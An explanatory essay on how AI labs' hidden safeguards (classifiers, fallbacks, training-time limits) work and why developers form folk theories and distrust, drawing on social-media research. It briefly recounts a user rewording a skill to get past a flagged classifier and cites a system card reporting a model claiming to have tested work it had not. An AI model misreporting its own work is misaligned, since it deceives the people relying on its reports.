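# How hidden AI safeguards lead developers to folk theories and distrust

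## What are AI safeguards, and what can a developer see of them?

AI safeguards are measures that a company adds to an AI model to stop it from helping with uses the company forbids or worries about. Some are behaviors the model learned in training. Others are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs, and a few apply to a customer's whole account. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest labs (companies that train and serve AI models), aim their safeguards mainly at cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic also guards against distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to copy that model's abilities.

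Most of these subjects overlap with legitimate work. Someone who looks for a security hole in a program to fix it does much the same things, up to the last step, as someone who wants to break in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an example from medicine, in which scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

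Developers are the people and firms that use a lab's model to build software, products or other models. Many reach the model through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the lab's servers. Others use a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which reads files, edits code and runs commands while it exchanges messages with the model. Either way, the developer gets back some text and a few fields of data, and knows only what these show about the lab's safeguards.

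Safeguards can be the main difference between two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone may use it. Organisations that work in security or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

### One request, from the tool to the answer

A hypothetical developer who runs a small online shop types into a coding agent: "Customers can use the same password-reset link twice. Find out why and fix it." The request is harmless, but it shares a lot of vocabulary with a request to attack a login page.

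The agent sends that sentence along with a system prompt (standing instructions from the tool's maker), the conversation so far, parts of the shop's code, and settings such as how long the model should reason. A safeguard may react to any of this, including parts the developer never wrote or has forgotten.

A lab can restrict a customer's account before it considers a request. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds may temporarily lose access to the models concerned, and requests then return an error. If a firm has not given each of its end users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes a milder measure in Codex. After repeated flags, every request from the account goes to a less capable model until the developer clears the flags through a vetting programme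 or the measure lapses. The shop's developer could therefore get a poor answer today because of last week's requests. A warning doesn't always help. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one developer complained of a warning that did not identify the prompt behind it. This is one person's report, and only OpenAI could check it.

**The input classifier.** A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads requests or answers and flags those that look forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds them. An input classifier reads only the request. To save computing power, the team used two classifiers in sequence. The first needs less computation and screens everything, then passes whatever looks suspicious (about a tenth of the traffic in one version)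 to a more accurate one, which decides. In the final design, the first stage is a "linear probe", which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal numbers as the model processes the text and converts that sum into a probability of harm. During training, the team averaged the score over neighbouring word fragments so that a single odd fragment would be less likely to get a whole text flagged.

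Developers can't see any of this machinery from outside. If a classifier stops the shop's request on Anthropic's API, the developer receives an empty answer with a field that marks a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that this counts as a successful response, so a developer who watches only the error rate will miss the refusal.

**The model's own refusal.** The model can still refuse a request that gets past the input classifier. Labs train models to do this, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to steal credentials. The refusal is ordinary text, and no field in the response marks it as a refusal.

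A lab may also limit a model during training by making it worse at a subject. ITPro reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had experimented, while training Claude Opus 4.7, with ways to "differentially reduce" its cybersecurity abilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other abilities alone. A developer's request doesn't trigger this kind of limit, so the lab has no event to report. The developer cannot tell from one weak answer whether the lab intended the weakness.

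A hidden safeguard changes a model's answer without notifying the user. The documented case is Claude Fable 5, which for a few days in June 2026 had such a safeguard against work on competing language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the wording of the original system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release. The card listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the lab adds to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of weights, which the lab can then apply to the model. With any of these methods, the user still gets an answer from the model they asked for, but it is less effective. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard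 visible.

Another classifier, the **output classifier**, may check the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers for requests and answers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each stretch of the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. If it stops an answer partway, the shop's developer gets incomplete code. OpenAI sometimes holds an answer back for a further check. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the developer then waits longer than usual and gets either the answer or a notice that the product cannot show it. The notice does not by itself mean that the developer broke a rule.

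Instead of refusing a flagged request, a lab can pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two main arrangements. In the apps, the switch is automatic and the user learns which model answered. On the API, the request stops unless the developer has opted in to a fallback, in which case the response names the model that answered. According to Vaughan, Codex shows a notice and records the other model's name in the log.

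These are disclosures, though a developer has to know where to look. A tool built on the API may not display the model's name. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a conversation that has fallen back once can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later turns lack the usual marker of a handover, because no model declined them. The shop's developer might move on to the colour of the buttons and still be getting answers from the weaker model. In *Ask HN*, a February 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News, a developer who suspected a silent switch from GPT-5.3-Codex posted a response log with GPT-5.2 in the model field. A forum thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the log illustrates the kind of trace that a fallback leaves.

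### False positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly Radar, encountered one with a Claude "skill", a set of written instructions for a recurring task. His skill read about a dozen news sites each day and produced a digest. After a couple of months it stopped, with a notice that Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged the message as possible cybersecurity work. He asked a second Claude session why, and it pointed to the skill's description of one site, which contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Loukides rewrote the description, but the original session still refused every request, even one to save the corrected file. A new session ran the skill without trouble.

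The second half of that story matches Anthropic's documentation, which tells developers to reset a conversation after a refusal because otherwise the refusals will continue. The first half is less certain, because Loukides had changed both the wording and the session before the skill worked again, and his diagnosis came from a model that was inferring the cause from an error message.

A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. When attacks are rare, these false positives can far outnumber the attacks caught. Suppose a lab receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

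- Harmful requests flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- All flagged requests: 95 + 9,999 = 10,094
- Share of flagged requests that are harmful: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

If a classifier correctly labels 99% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, more than 99% of its alarms are still false because the base rate, the share of harmful requests in the traffic, is so low. For even half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

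Real systems can do far better than the invented one. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. At the newer rate, a million requests would produce 500 flags. If only 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 400 flags would still be false alarms. These classifiers also chiefly targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary software work seldom touches on.

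Cybersecurity is much closer to programmers' daily work, and Anthropic chose to flag more requests there. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many requests. It is also an average, and a security engineer will trigger the classifier far more often than someone who writes marketing copy.

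The margin also changes over time. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that, by its own account, flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. In August it narrowed the biology safeguards, which had blocked almost every biology question since launch, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. A developer who changed nothing could have seen some coding requests start to fail that summer and some biology requests start to work.

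### Causes that have nothing to do with safeguards

Suppose the shop's developer now gets a bad answer with no notice attached, and the link still works twice. Several ordinary causes would produce this result.

One is chance, since a language model normally picks each word fragment partly at random, so the same request can produce a good repair one time and a poor one the next. Chemists who tested the model behind Fable 5 for Anthropic listed "inconsistent estimates across re-prompting" among its weaknesses. Another is error, which in these models can look like bad faith. The same system card gives examples in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and reported a software release as healthy without checking enough.

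Developers also encounter faults and changes in the service around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three of them. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, so developers who never touched the setting got less thorough work. A bug kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. A new line in the system prompt, meant to shorten answers, hurt the quality of the code. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but uneven decline. Anthropic at first had difficulty telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, even with its own logs and test suites, and a single developer has only a few answers to judge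 from.

A refusal can also have more than one cause. If a developer has set up a fallback on Anthropic's API and the substitute model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so heavy load can make the safeguard look stricter.

People who cannot see the cause of a problem still have to decide whether to rephrase, retry, switch to another lab, or complain in public. A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works that people use to decide how to act. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability. The table indicates how little information a developer has for forming either one. The row for a weaker answer without a notice has the most entries and the least informative clues.

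| What the developer sees | Safeguards that fit | Other causes that fit | What may tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request fails with an error | Account restriction; a block on the single request | Overload; rate limit; badly formed request | The error code |
| The answer is empty or breaks off | Input or output classifier | Length limit; lost connection | The field that gives the reason for stopping |
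| The model declines in ordinary prose | The model's own refusal | The model misread the request | No field in the response |
| The answer takes unusually long | Additional safety check | Long reasoning; busy servers | A notice, if the tool shows one |
| Another model's name appears | Fallback; rerouting of the whole account | A setting in the developer's own tool | A notice or a marker of the handover, if there is one |
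| The answer is weaker and no notice appears | Training-time limit; hidden change; a fallback that the tool does not display | Random variation; serving bug; changed default setting; ordinary mistake | The model's name can reveal a fallback; for the rest, only repeated tests or word from the lab |

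## What does research on social media show about how people explain hidden algorithms?

Facebook users had to guess at hidden causes years before developers did. Facebook's News Feed, the list of friends' posts on the site's home page, leaves out many of the posts it could show. By the mid-2010s, the program that chose which posts to show weighed close to 100,000 factors, and the page did not list the posts it left out. Researchers who study how people use computers began to ask whether users knew that a program was choosing for them, knowledge they call algorithmic awareness. They also asked what users thought the program was doing, which led them to study folk theories.

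### Finding out that there is a filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas so that the group roughly resembled the US population in gender, age, race and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something public and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed and expected to see the post. The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool they had built for the study, which showed in side-by-side columns everything the person's friends had posted over up to a week and only the posts Facebook had put in the feed.

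The 25 participants already had explanations for posts they had missed. Some blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Others had drawn conclusions about their friends, which FeedVis proved wrong in 11 cases. Seven of these people had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed simply did not post. One thought that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Another had taken a friend's silence as a sign that the two of them weren't close. None of them had felt that an explanation was missing. They had attributed the filter's effects to causes they already knew about, either themselves or other people.

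The 15 participants who knew about the filter opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against seven times for the others. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they mentioned the statistics that Facebook gives managers, such as how many people's feeds a post has reached. All six who had never used the feed's settings were unaware. Awareness did not vary noticeably with years of membership, number of friends or the share of posts hidden. People had learned very little from long exposure to the filter's results, but those who compared results or tried to change them were more likely to know about it. The study had no control group, so it is also possible that people who already suspected a filter were the ones who went looking through the settings.

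Many participants were annoyed or angry when they first saw the missing posts. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter, because much of what it hid was birthday greetings and chatter between other people. When the researchers let them rearrange the posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". They were much less content with how Facebook ranked their friends, and moved 43% of them. Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One of the 24 said it now felt "less personal" when posts got few replies. The participant who had misjudged her friendship had stopped using Facebook because it had neither shown her everything nor told her what it was doing.

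A survey from the same year suggests that far more people were aware of the filtering. Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray asked 464 Facebook users whether the feed showed them every post by their friends. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) reports that 75% thought it did not and 8% thought it did. The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Asking whether a feed shows everything suggests that it might not, and people can answer "no" just because they know they miss things. Both figures are also more than ten years old, so neither is a good guide to how many people know about feed filters today. Eslami and colleagues' account of what people do when they don't know about them has lasted better.

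### How a suspicion becomes a theory

A year later, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and collected ten folk theories of how the filter chose posts. Some users thought it favoured the people and kinds of post they had interacted with. Others thought it balanced types of friends or types of content, and one theory was that the choice was random. Participants who used an interface with "seams", visible hints about what the automation was doing, could form theories quickly.

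Forty interviews can show that a theory exists but not how widely people hold it. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. With a second sample of 1,547, they grouped the metaphors into underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. They repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people.

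Bucher was more interested in the moments that led people to theorise. Between October 2014 and June 2015, she searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm and wrote to 47 people who had made them. Of these, 25 agreed to answer questions by email. They had mostly noticed the algorithm when it did something they disliked. Lucas, a 25-year-old software tester, had tweeted that he was "pretty sure" the algorithm was getting worse, because the same five or six stories had been at the top of his feed for hours. Others called the algorithm "broken" or said they hated it.

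One of the 25, an independent musician whom Bucher calls Michael, believed that a post had to attract likes and comments within about ten minutes or few people would see it, so he chose the day and wording carefully. When he released an album, he did everything his theory recommended but got only 35 plays and no downloads. Michael also suspected that Facebook showed only posts that people had paid to promote, in which case the choice of day couldn't matter much. Such inconsistencies are common in folk theories. Experiments in cognitive science have found that people build these theories from fragments, worry little about whether the fragments agree, and can hold rival theories at the same time.

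Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people imagine and experience algorithms, and what this leads them to do. Her participants reworded posts, liked friends' posts to push them up the ranking, and clicked on contradictory things to confuse the system. Facebook's algorithm learns from this kind of behaviour, so if enough people act on a theory about the algorithm, they can change how it works. Her sample consists of people who had already complained or wondered aloud in public, so it is suitable for studying what such people think but not for estimating how many there are.

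Some people feel strongly about an algorithm even though they have little idea how it works. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by relevance instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, and DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 of their tweets from 71,171 accounts and sorted 10,050 of them by hand. Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive, but only 23% expressed any idea of what the algorithm would do.

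The researchers divided those ideas into two kinds. "Abstract" theories treat the algorithm as an outside force that will change things somehow, as in the tweet that gave the paper its title. "Operational" theories name a criterion the algorithm would use, such as a tweet's popularity, its relevance to the reader or Twitter's own interests. About 31% of the theories were operational. People with a specific complaint, such as no longer being able to follow a football match live, had operational theories more often than chance would predict. Among those who accused Twitter of chasing money and also had a theory, 69% expected the algorithm to show whatever Twitter wanted them to see.

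The data cover only five days, so they can't show whether people move from vague dread to an understanding of the mechanism and make better complaints as they do. DeVito and his co-authors point out that the order could be the reverse, with people who are already upset working out a theory to justify it. The protesters were also objecting to a system that none of them had used. According to DeVito and his co-authors, Twitter only added some small features that promoted relevant tweets.

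### Where the theories come from

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of how people put a theory together. The researchers interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a large university in the American Midwest about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, whichever each person posted on most. The interviewer noted every factor that the participant thought might decide who saw their posts, wrote each one on a card, and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how they thought the platform worked. In a second round, the participant got extra cards with factors from earlier research and could add them or leave them out.

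Almost all participants (89%) relied on what they saw on the platform, and some reasoned quite carefully. An exchange student from Singapore ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts by friends in the United States did not rank above those by friends at home. Another participant took a button for hiding similar content as proof that Facebook sorted posts by content. A third reasoned that Instagram must put celebrities first because they bring it money. Half of the participants combined their own observations with what they had heard from friends or read in articles.

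Combining sources can make people too confident in their explanations. One participant had noticed as a teenager that comments and likes affected what they saw on Facebook, and became sure of it after hearing the same from a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit. If the person who wrote the Reddit post had also only watched a feed, the boyfriend's account added another user's observations but no information from inside Facebook.

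The card exercise also showed how firmly people held their theories. The researchers classed 17 of the 28 participants as malleable because they rearranged their cards when they learned of new factors or admitted under questioning that they were guessing. The eight classed as rigid ignored the new cards, gave them low priority or used them only where they fitted, and some claimed expertise. This group mostly extrapolated from their own observations, with little input from others. In a separate comparison, everyone who relied only on the platform for information had above-average internet skills, while everyone who relied only on outside sources had below-average skills. These groups were small and drawn mostly from students, so the patterns are only hypotheses to test on other people.

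### Shadowbanning

These users were all trying to explain a system that treated everybody's posts in broadly the same way, whereas a user who believes in a shadowban thinks the platform has singled them out. Shadowbanning means reducing the reach of a person's posts without telling them. It is the closest thing on social media to a hidden safeguard on an AI model, because both give the user a worse result without notice. A dull post, a badly timed one or a change in the ranking would look the same to the user, and only the company has the records.

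Disputes about shadowbanning are partly about what the word means. In a 2018 blog post, *Setting the record straight on shadow banning*, Twitter denied the practice, which it defined as making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone except the person who wrote them. The same post explained that Twitter ranked tweets and tried to rank those from accounts it considered to be acting in bad faith lower, which is what many users meant by "shadowban". A company and its critics can therefore both be accurate and still each think the other is lying.

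Sarah Myers West's *Censored, suspended, shadowbanned* (2018) is based on a survey of 519 people whose social media posts or accounts had been moderated. Platforms had often told them little about what they had done wrong, so they came up with their own explanations, such as reports from hostile users or political bias at the company. Myers West argued that moderation could teach people the rules if platforms explained their decisions. Her respondents came forward because they had been moderated, so the survey can't show how often moderated users in general get the reason wrong.

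Guessing right matters more to people who earn money from their posts. Sophie Bishop's *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip* (2019) describes how beauty vloggers trade theories about the recommendation system, and tactics based on them, to stay visible and keep their income steady. Bishop uses the word "gossip" with respect. Creators who compare notes have more cases to draw on than any of them has alone, and they learn from people with the same problem. Gossip can also spread a mistake through a whole trade, and a creator who changes her videos because of it may never learn whether the change had any effect.

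In *The shadow banning controversy* (2022), Laura Savolainen analysed users' discussions of shadowbanning as "algorithmic folklore", beliefs and stories about moderation that people pass on informally and that may contradict the official account. She took no position on whether platforms shadowban. She found people trying hard to obey rules that nobody had shown them. *A Hypothesis and Four Theses*, an essay on algorithmic folklore, proposes that if every innovation brings a folklore with it, we should expect algorithms to have one too. Savolainen's dissertation, *Who is the algorithm?* (2023), adds that social media has become more important as a place of work while it steers what people do there. That helps explain why users put so much effort into following rules they can't see.

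Kelley Cotter makes the sharpest criticism of the platforms in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), a paper whose title states the platform's position, not hers. It draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on what people in their community wrote online. Cotter coined the term "black box gaslighting" for what she thinks can happen when users notice a pattern and the company denies it. Because everyone assumes the company must know best, the users begin to doubt an observation that was sound. The denial is also hard to challenge because the company's secrecy prevents users from proving their case.

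Interviews can show that a platform's denial undermined people's confidence, but checking whether their observations were correct requires data on what the platform did. Cotter's argument is about who gets believed, so it doesn't depend on every claimed shadowban being real. Still, "gaslighting" is a fair word only where the users were at least partly right.

Twitter had sometimes attributed restrictions on accounts to bugs. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021), Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan tested this explanation. They examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles from outside the company, looking for signs of reduced visibility, such as an account that didn't appear in searches. Random bugs should scatter restricted accounts across the network of interactions, while restrictions that spread through groups of users, somewhat like an infection,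 should leave restricted accounts near each other. The researchers found that random bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation and that restricted accounts tended to cluster.

Clustering is strong evidence because random bugs would rarely cause it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bug restricts 1% of accounts, each independently of the others. A group of 20 people who talk to one another would have 0.2 restricted accounts on average, so usually none.

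- Chance that exactly 5 of the 20 are restricted: 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000013
- Chance that 5 or more are restricted: about 0.0000014, or roughly 1 in 730,000

One such group among millions of users could be luck. If they are common, the restrictions can't be independent of one another.

The test does not rule out a fault, because faults can cluster too. If a spam filter misreads the slang of some hobby, it will restrict a whole circle of friends who share the hobby, even if nobody at the company intended it. Le Merrer and his colleagues showed that Twitter's explanation was a poor fit if "bug" meant a random glitch. Only Twitter's records could settle whether the pattern came from a policy or from a filter that made systematic mistakes.

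### What a folk theory is good for

People judge a folk theory mainly by whether it helps them. DeVito and colleagues' 2018 interviews include a student from India whose Instagram photographs got little attention until the student looked up a football tournament and noticed that hashtags seemed to determine the search results. The student then started using hashtags, believing they mattered most for reach, and got more attention from the intended audience. Hashtags may have played a smaller part in this than the student thought, but the theory was still useful.

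Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* recalls an older example, a 1986 study of how people understand their thermostats. Some people think, correctly, that a thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others think it works like a valve, with a higher setting making heat come out faster. Someone who believes the valve theory and comes home to a cold house will turn the dial far up, which doesn't warm the rooms any sooner and may leave them too hot. But they will also believe, correctly, that a lower setting burns less fuel. A wrong theory can lead to good decisions for years before it leads to a bad one, and the two kinds of decision feel the same to the person making them.

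Social media feeds give users much less feedback than a thermostat, whose effect they can feel in the room. Eslami and colleagues mention research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures were everywhere because other users liked them and the algorithm spread popular posts. Blocking the mothers did reduce the number of baby pictures in the feed, which must have looked like confirmation to the users who did it.

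So a folk theory can be right about an effect but wrong about its cause, and using the theory successfully will not reveal the mistake. The mistake then harms whoever is wrongly blamed, who in Eslami and colleagues' study was often a friend.

### The objection to the name

Calling someone's explanation a folk theory can sound like calling it ignorant, and DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz do describe folk theories of algorithms as generally oversimplified and often inaccurate. In a dispute such as the one over shadowbanning, the label can do harm by leading people to judge explanations by who offers them. They treat a company's statement as information and a user's as folklore, even when the company has an interest in the answer and the user has kept careful records. Cotter's work makes this worry more serious, because people are easier to talk out of what they know when it already has an inferior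 name.

Several researchers have tried to describe these explanations without disparaging the people who hold them. Bucher says explicitly that the algorithmic imaginary is not a kind of false belief. DeVito and colleagues define folk theories by their purpose, which is to explain what a system does. When participants asked for the right answer, the interviewers said they did not know it either. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, writes that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated the speaker is. On this view, researchers and policymakers also have folk theories, alongside their technical knowledge.

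These definitions answer the objection to the concept, but people can still use the word carelessly and conclude that an explanation is false because somebody arrived at it informally. Separating the observation from the explanation avoids this error. "My posts reach fewer people than they did in March" is an observation that statistics can confirm. "Instagram is punishing me" is a claim about a cause and a motive, and it can be false even when the observation is true. The developers who complained in spring 2026 that Claude Code had got worse were right about that, whatever they believed about the reason.

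### Language models and cars

Lin's paper applies the idea of folk theories to language models. It is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how common each belief is. Lin examines what is right and what is overstated in six popular beliefs, including "it's just autocomplete" and "it's the average of the internet". Several began as careful arguments with a limited scope. For example, "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, their data and the harms of human-sounding text. It became a folk theory when people separated it from that critique and used it as a complete account of what language models are.

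One of the six is about safeguards. Many people think that the training that makes a model helpful and harmless is a removable filter around a neutral core. Lin explains that this training changes the same weights (learned numbers) that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it can't simply be switched off, and undoing it may affect other abilities. The belief is partly right about the systems developers use, because labs can remove or adjust their classifiers without changing the model. A developer who holds the filter theory will expect every limit to be removable, while someone who applies Lin's correction too broadly might blame the model for a refusal that came from a classifier.

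Lin also cites research in which users confused generating text with looking up information, and misunderstood what a chatbot stores about them. In focus groups, researchers have found that ordinary users' theories about chatbots shape how they talk to them, much as people's theories about social media feeds shaped what they posted.

Drivers of partly automated cars get faster feedback than any of these users, sometimes while traveling at high speed. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who had owned such a car for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas, and 13 were men. These cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to be ready to take over, so the driver's theory about when the system fails affects safety.

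Most of the theories were about what the car could detect. One driver said that it stopped at the crest of a hill because it couldn't detect that the road continued. Another had watched his car swerve around a deer and then drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A third had concluded that it avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. A Tesla driver thought that the system froze in cities because it had too much to process, whereas a Polestar driver thought that it stopped working on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota because it had too little. Both could be right about their own cars, which run different software, but neither could check.

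The drivers could still use their theories to decide when to keep their hands on the wheel. One driver switched the autopilot off in crowded tourist areas because he didn't trust it around so many people. This is a rough form of calibrated trust. He needs to know where the car performs badly, but he doesn't have to be right about the cause. Being able to see the road helps, because when the car brakes for nothing, he knows at once that it has made a mistake, even if he can't tell why. By contrast, a Facebook user in 2015 could miss a friend's posts for years without noticing that anything was wrong.

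### How far this applies to developers

None of these studies asked developers how they explain a suspected safeguard, so what the findings imply for developers is inference. The participants most like developers are those who published for an audience and tracked how their work performed. The seven page managers in Eslami and colleagues' study all knew that Facebook filtered posts, and they could see from their statistics that some posts reached more people than others, but not why. Developers often have more information. Someone who reads the refusal field on Anthropic's API doesn't need a folk theory to tell whether a safeguard acted, though they may still not know the rule behind it.

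Without such a field, a developer may be worse off than a Facebook user. FeedVis could compare everything that friends had posted with everything that the feed had shown because Facebook's interface for programmers supplied both. Anyone could make a rough version of this comparison by visiting a friend's page. A developer who gets a weak answer from a language model has no equivalent page that shows what the model would have written without a safeguard.

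The largest difference between developers and the people in these studies is that developers can run tests. But detecting a drop in performance can take many attempts. Suppose a model's success rate on a certain kind of task falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance threshold, a developer would need about 290 attempts from before the change and 290 from after it. A dozen bad answers from one afternoon aren't enough, and few people will have saved 290 attempts from before they became suspicious.

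Pooling results would help developers, as it does Bishop's vloggers, provided that they share their logs as well as their opinions. They could even use the approach of Le Merrer and his colleagues to check how poor answers cluster. If poor answers cluster by subject, with requests that mention security doing worse than others of the same difficulty, a safeguard becomes more likely. If they cluster by date across all subjects, a fault in the service is the better guess. Neither pattern would be proof because, as on Twitter, a faulty filter and a deliberate one can produce the same clusters.

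Technical skill only partly helps people explain hidden algorithms. Perry and Ammari repeat a well-known list of three sources of opacity: companies keep secrets, users lack technical knowledge, and some systems learn behaviour that their own designers can't fully explain. Being a good programmer helps only with the second. DeVito and colleagues' interviews hint that skill may even be a disadvantage, since the participants who relied only on the platform for information all had above-average internet skills, and those with rigid theories also tended to trust their own observations. The study doesn't show that the skilled participants were the rigid ones. Still, an experienced developer has good reason to trust what he sees in a log, and may trust it just as much when the log can't contain the answer.

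Developers probably also blame familiar causes, because the habit doesn't depend on a particular technology. Facebook users who had never heard of the filter blamed their own scrolling or their friends. A developer who doesn't know that a tool has fallen back to a weaker model may blame the wording of a prompt and spend an hour rewriting it. Once he learns that hidden safeguards exist, he can blame them for almost any disappointing answer. Eslami and colleagues' participants could check their explanations against the second column in FeedVis. A comparable study of developers would have to compare what they believed about a particular request with the lab's record of what happened to it.

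## Why do developers read bugs and quiet changes as deliberate downgrades?

After a run of complaints, a lab sometimes publishes an account of what went wrong. Because the lab is under suspicion, its account is better evidence about dates and mechanisms than about motives. But it still lets outsiders check what developers believed against something besides other developers' opinions.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

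By July 2023, many heavy users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were convinced that it had gotten worse. After an alleged leak of the model's design, a claim spread that OpenAI had lowered the model's performance to save computing time and money. Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied this on Twitter and wrote that each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized, The Decoder reported, that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed. Some users took the denial as gaslighting.

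A paper published that month seemed to prove them right. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared fixed versions of GPT-4 from March and June. The June version did far worse on one test, which asked whether a number was prime. Futurism called the study "a compelling datapoint against" Welinder's hypothesis.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers in the paper's first version were prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on a list of primes, 100% on a list of composites and 50% on an even mix, though its knowledge of arithmetic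 is the same each time. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the paper did not show a loss of capability. Labs regularly retune a model's behaviour at low cost, while most of its abilities come from an expensive first stage of training that they do not repeat.

Their objection is weaker against the revised paper. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% for the March snapshot to 51.1% for the June one. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The March snapshot followed it, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June snapshot mostly gave a bare yes or no. When the researchers left out that instruction, the March score was only 59.6%, so most of the March snapshot's advantage came from following it.

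The two teams also chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March snapshot could therefore have been guessing on the hard numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor thought, and still have done better on an ordinary mix.

GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, improved on the same prime-number test from 49.6% to 76.2%. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Zaharia confirmed that the team was not suggesting OpenAI had made its models worse on purpose. The paper contains no evidence about why OpenAI's model began to give shorter answers, though these cost less to produce.

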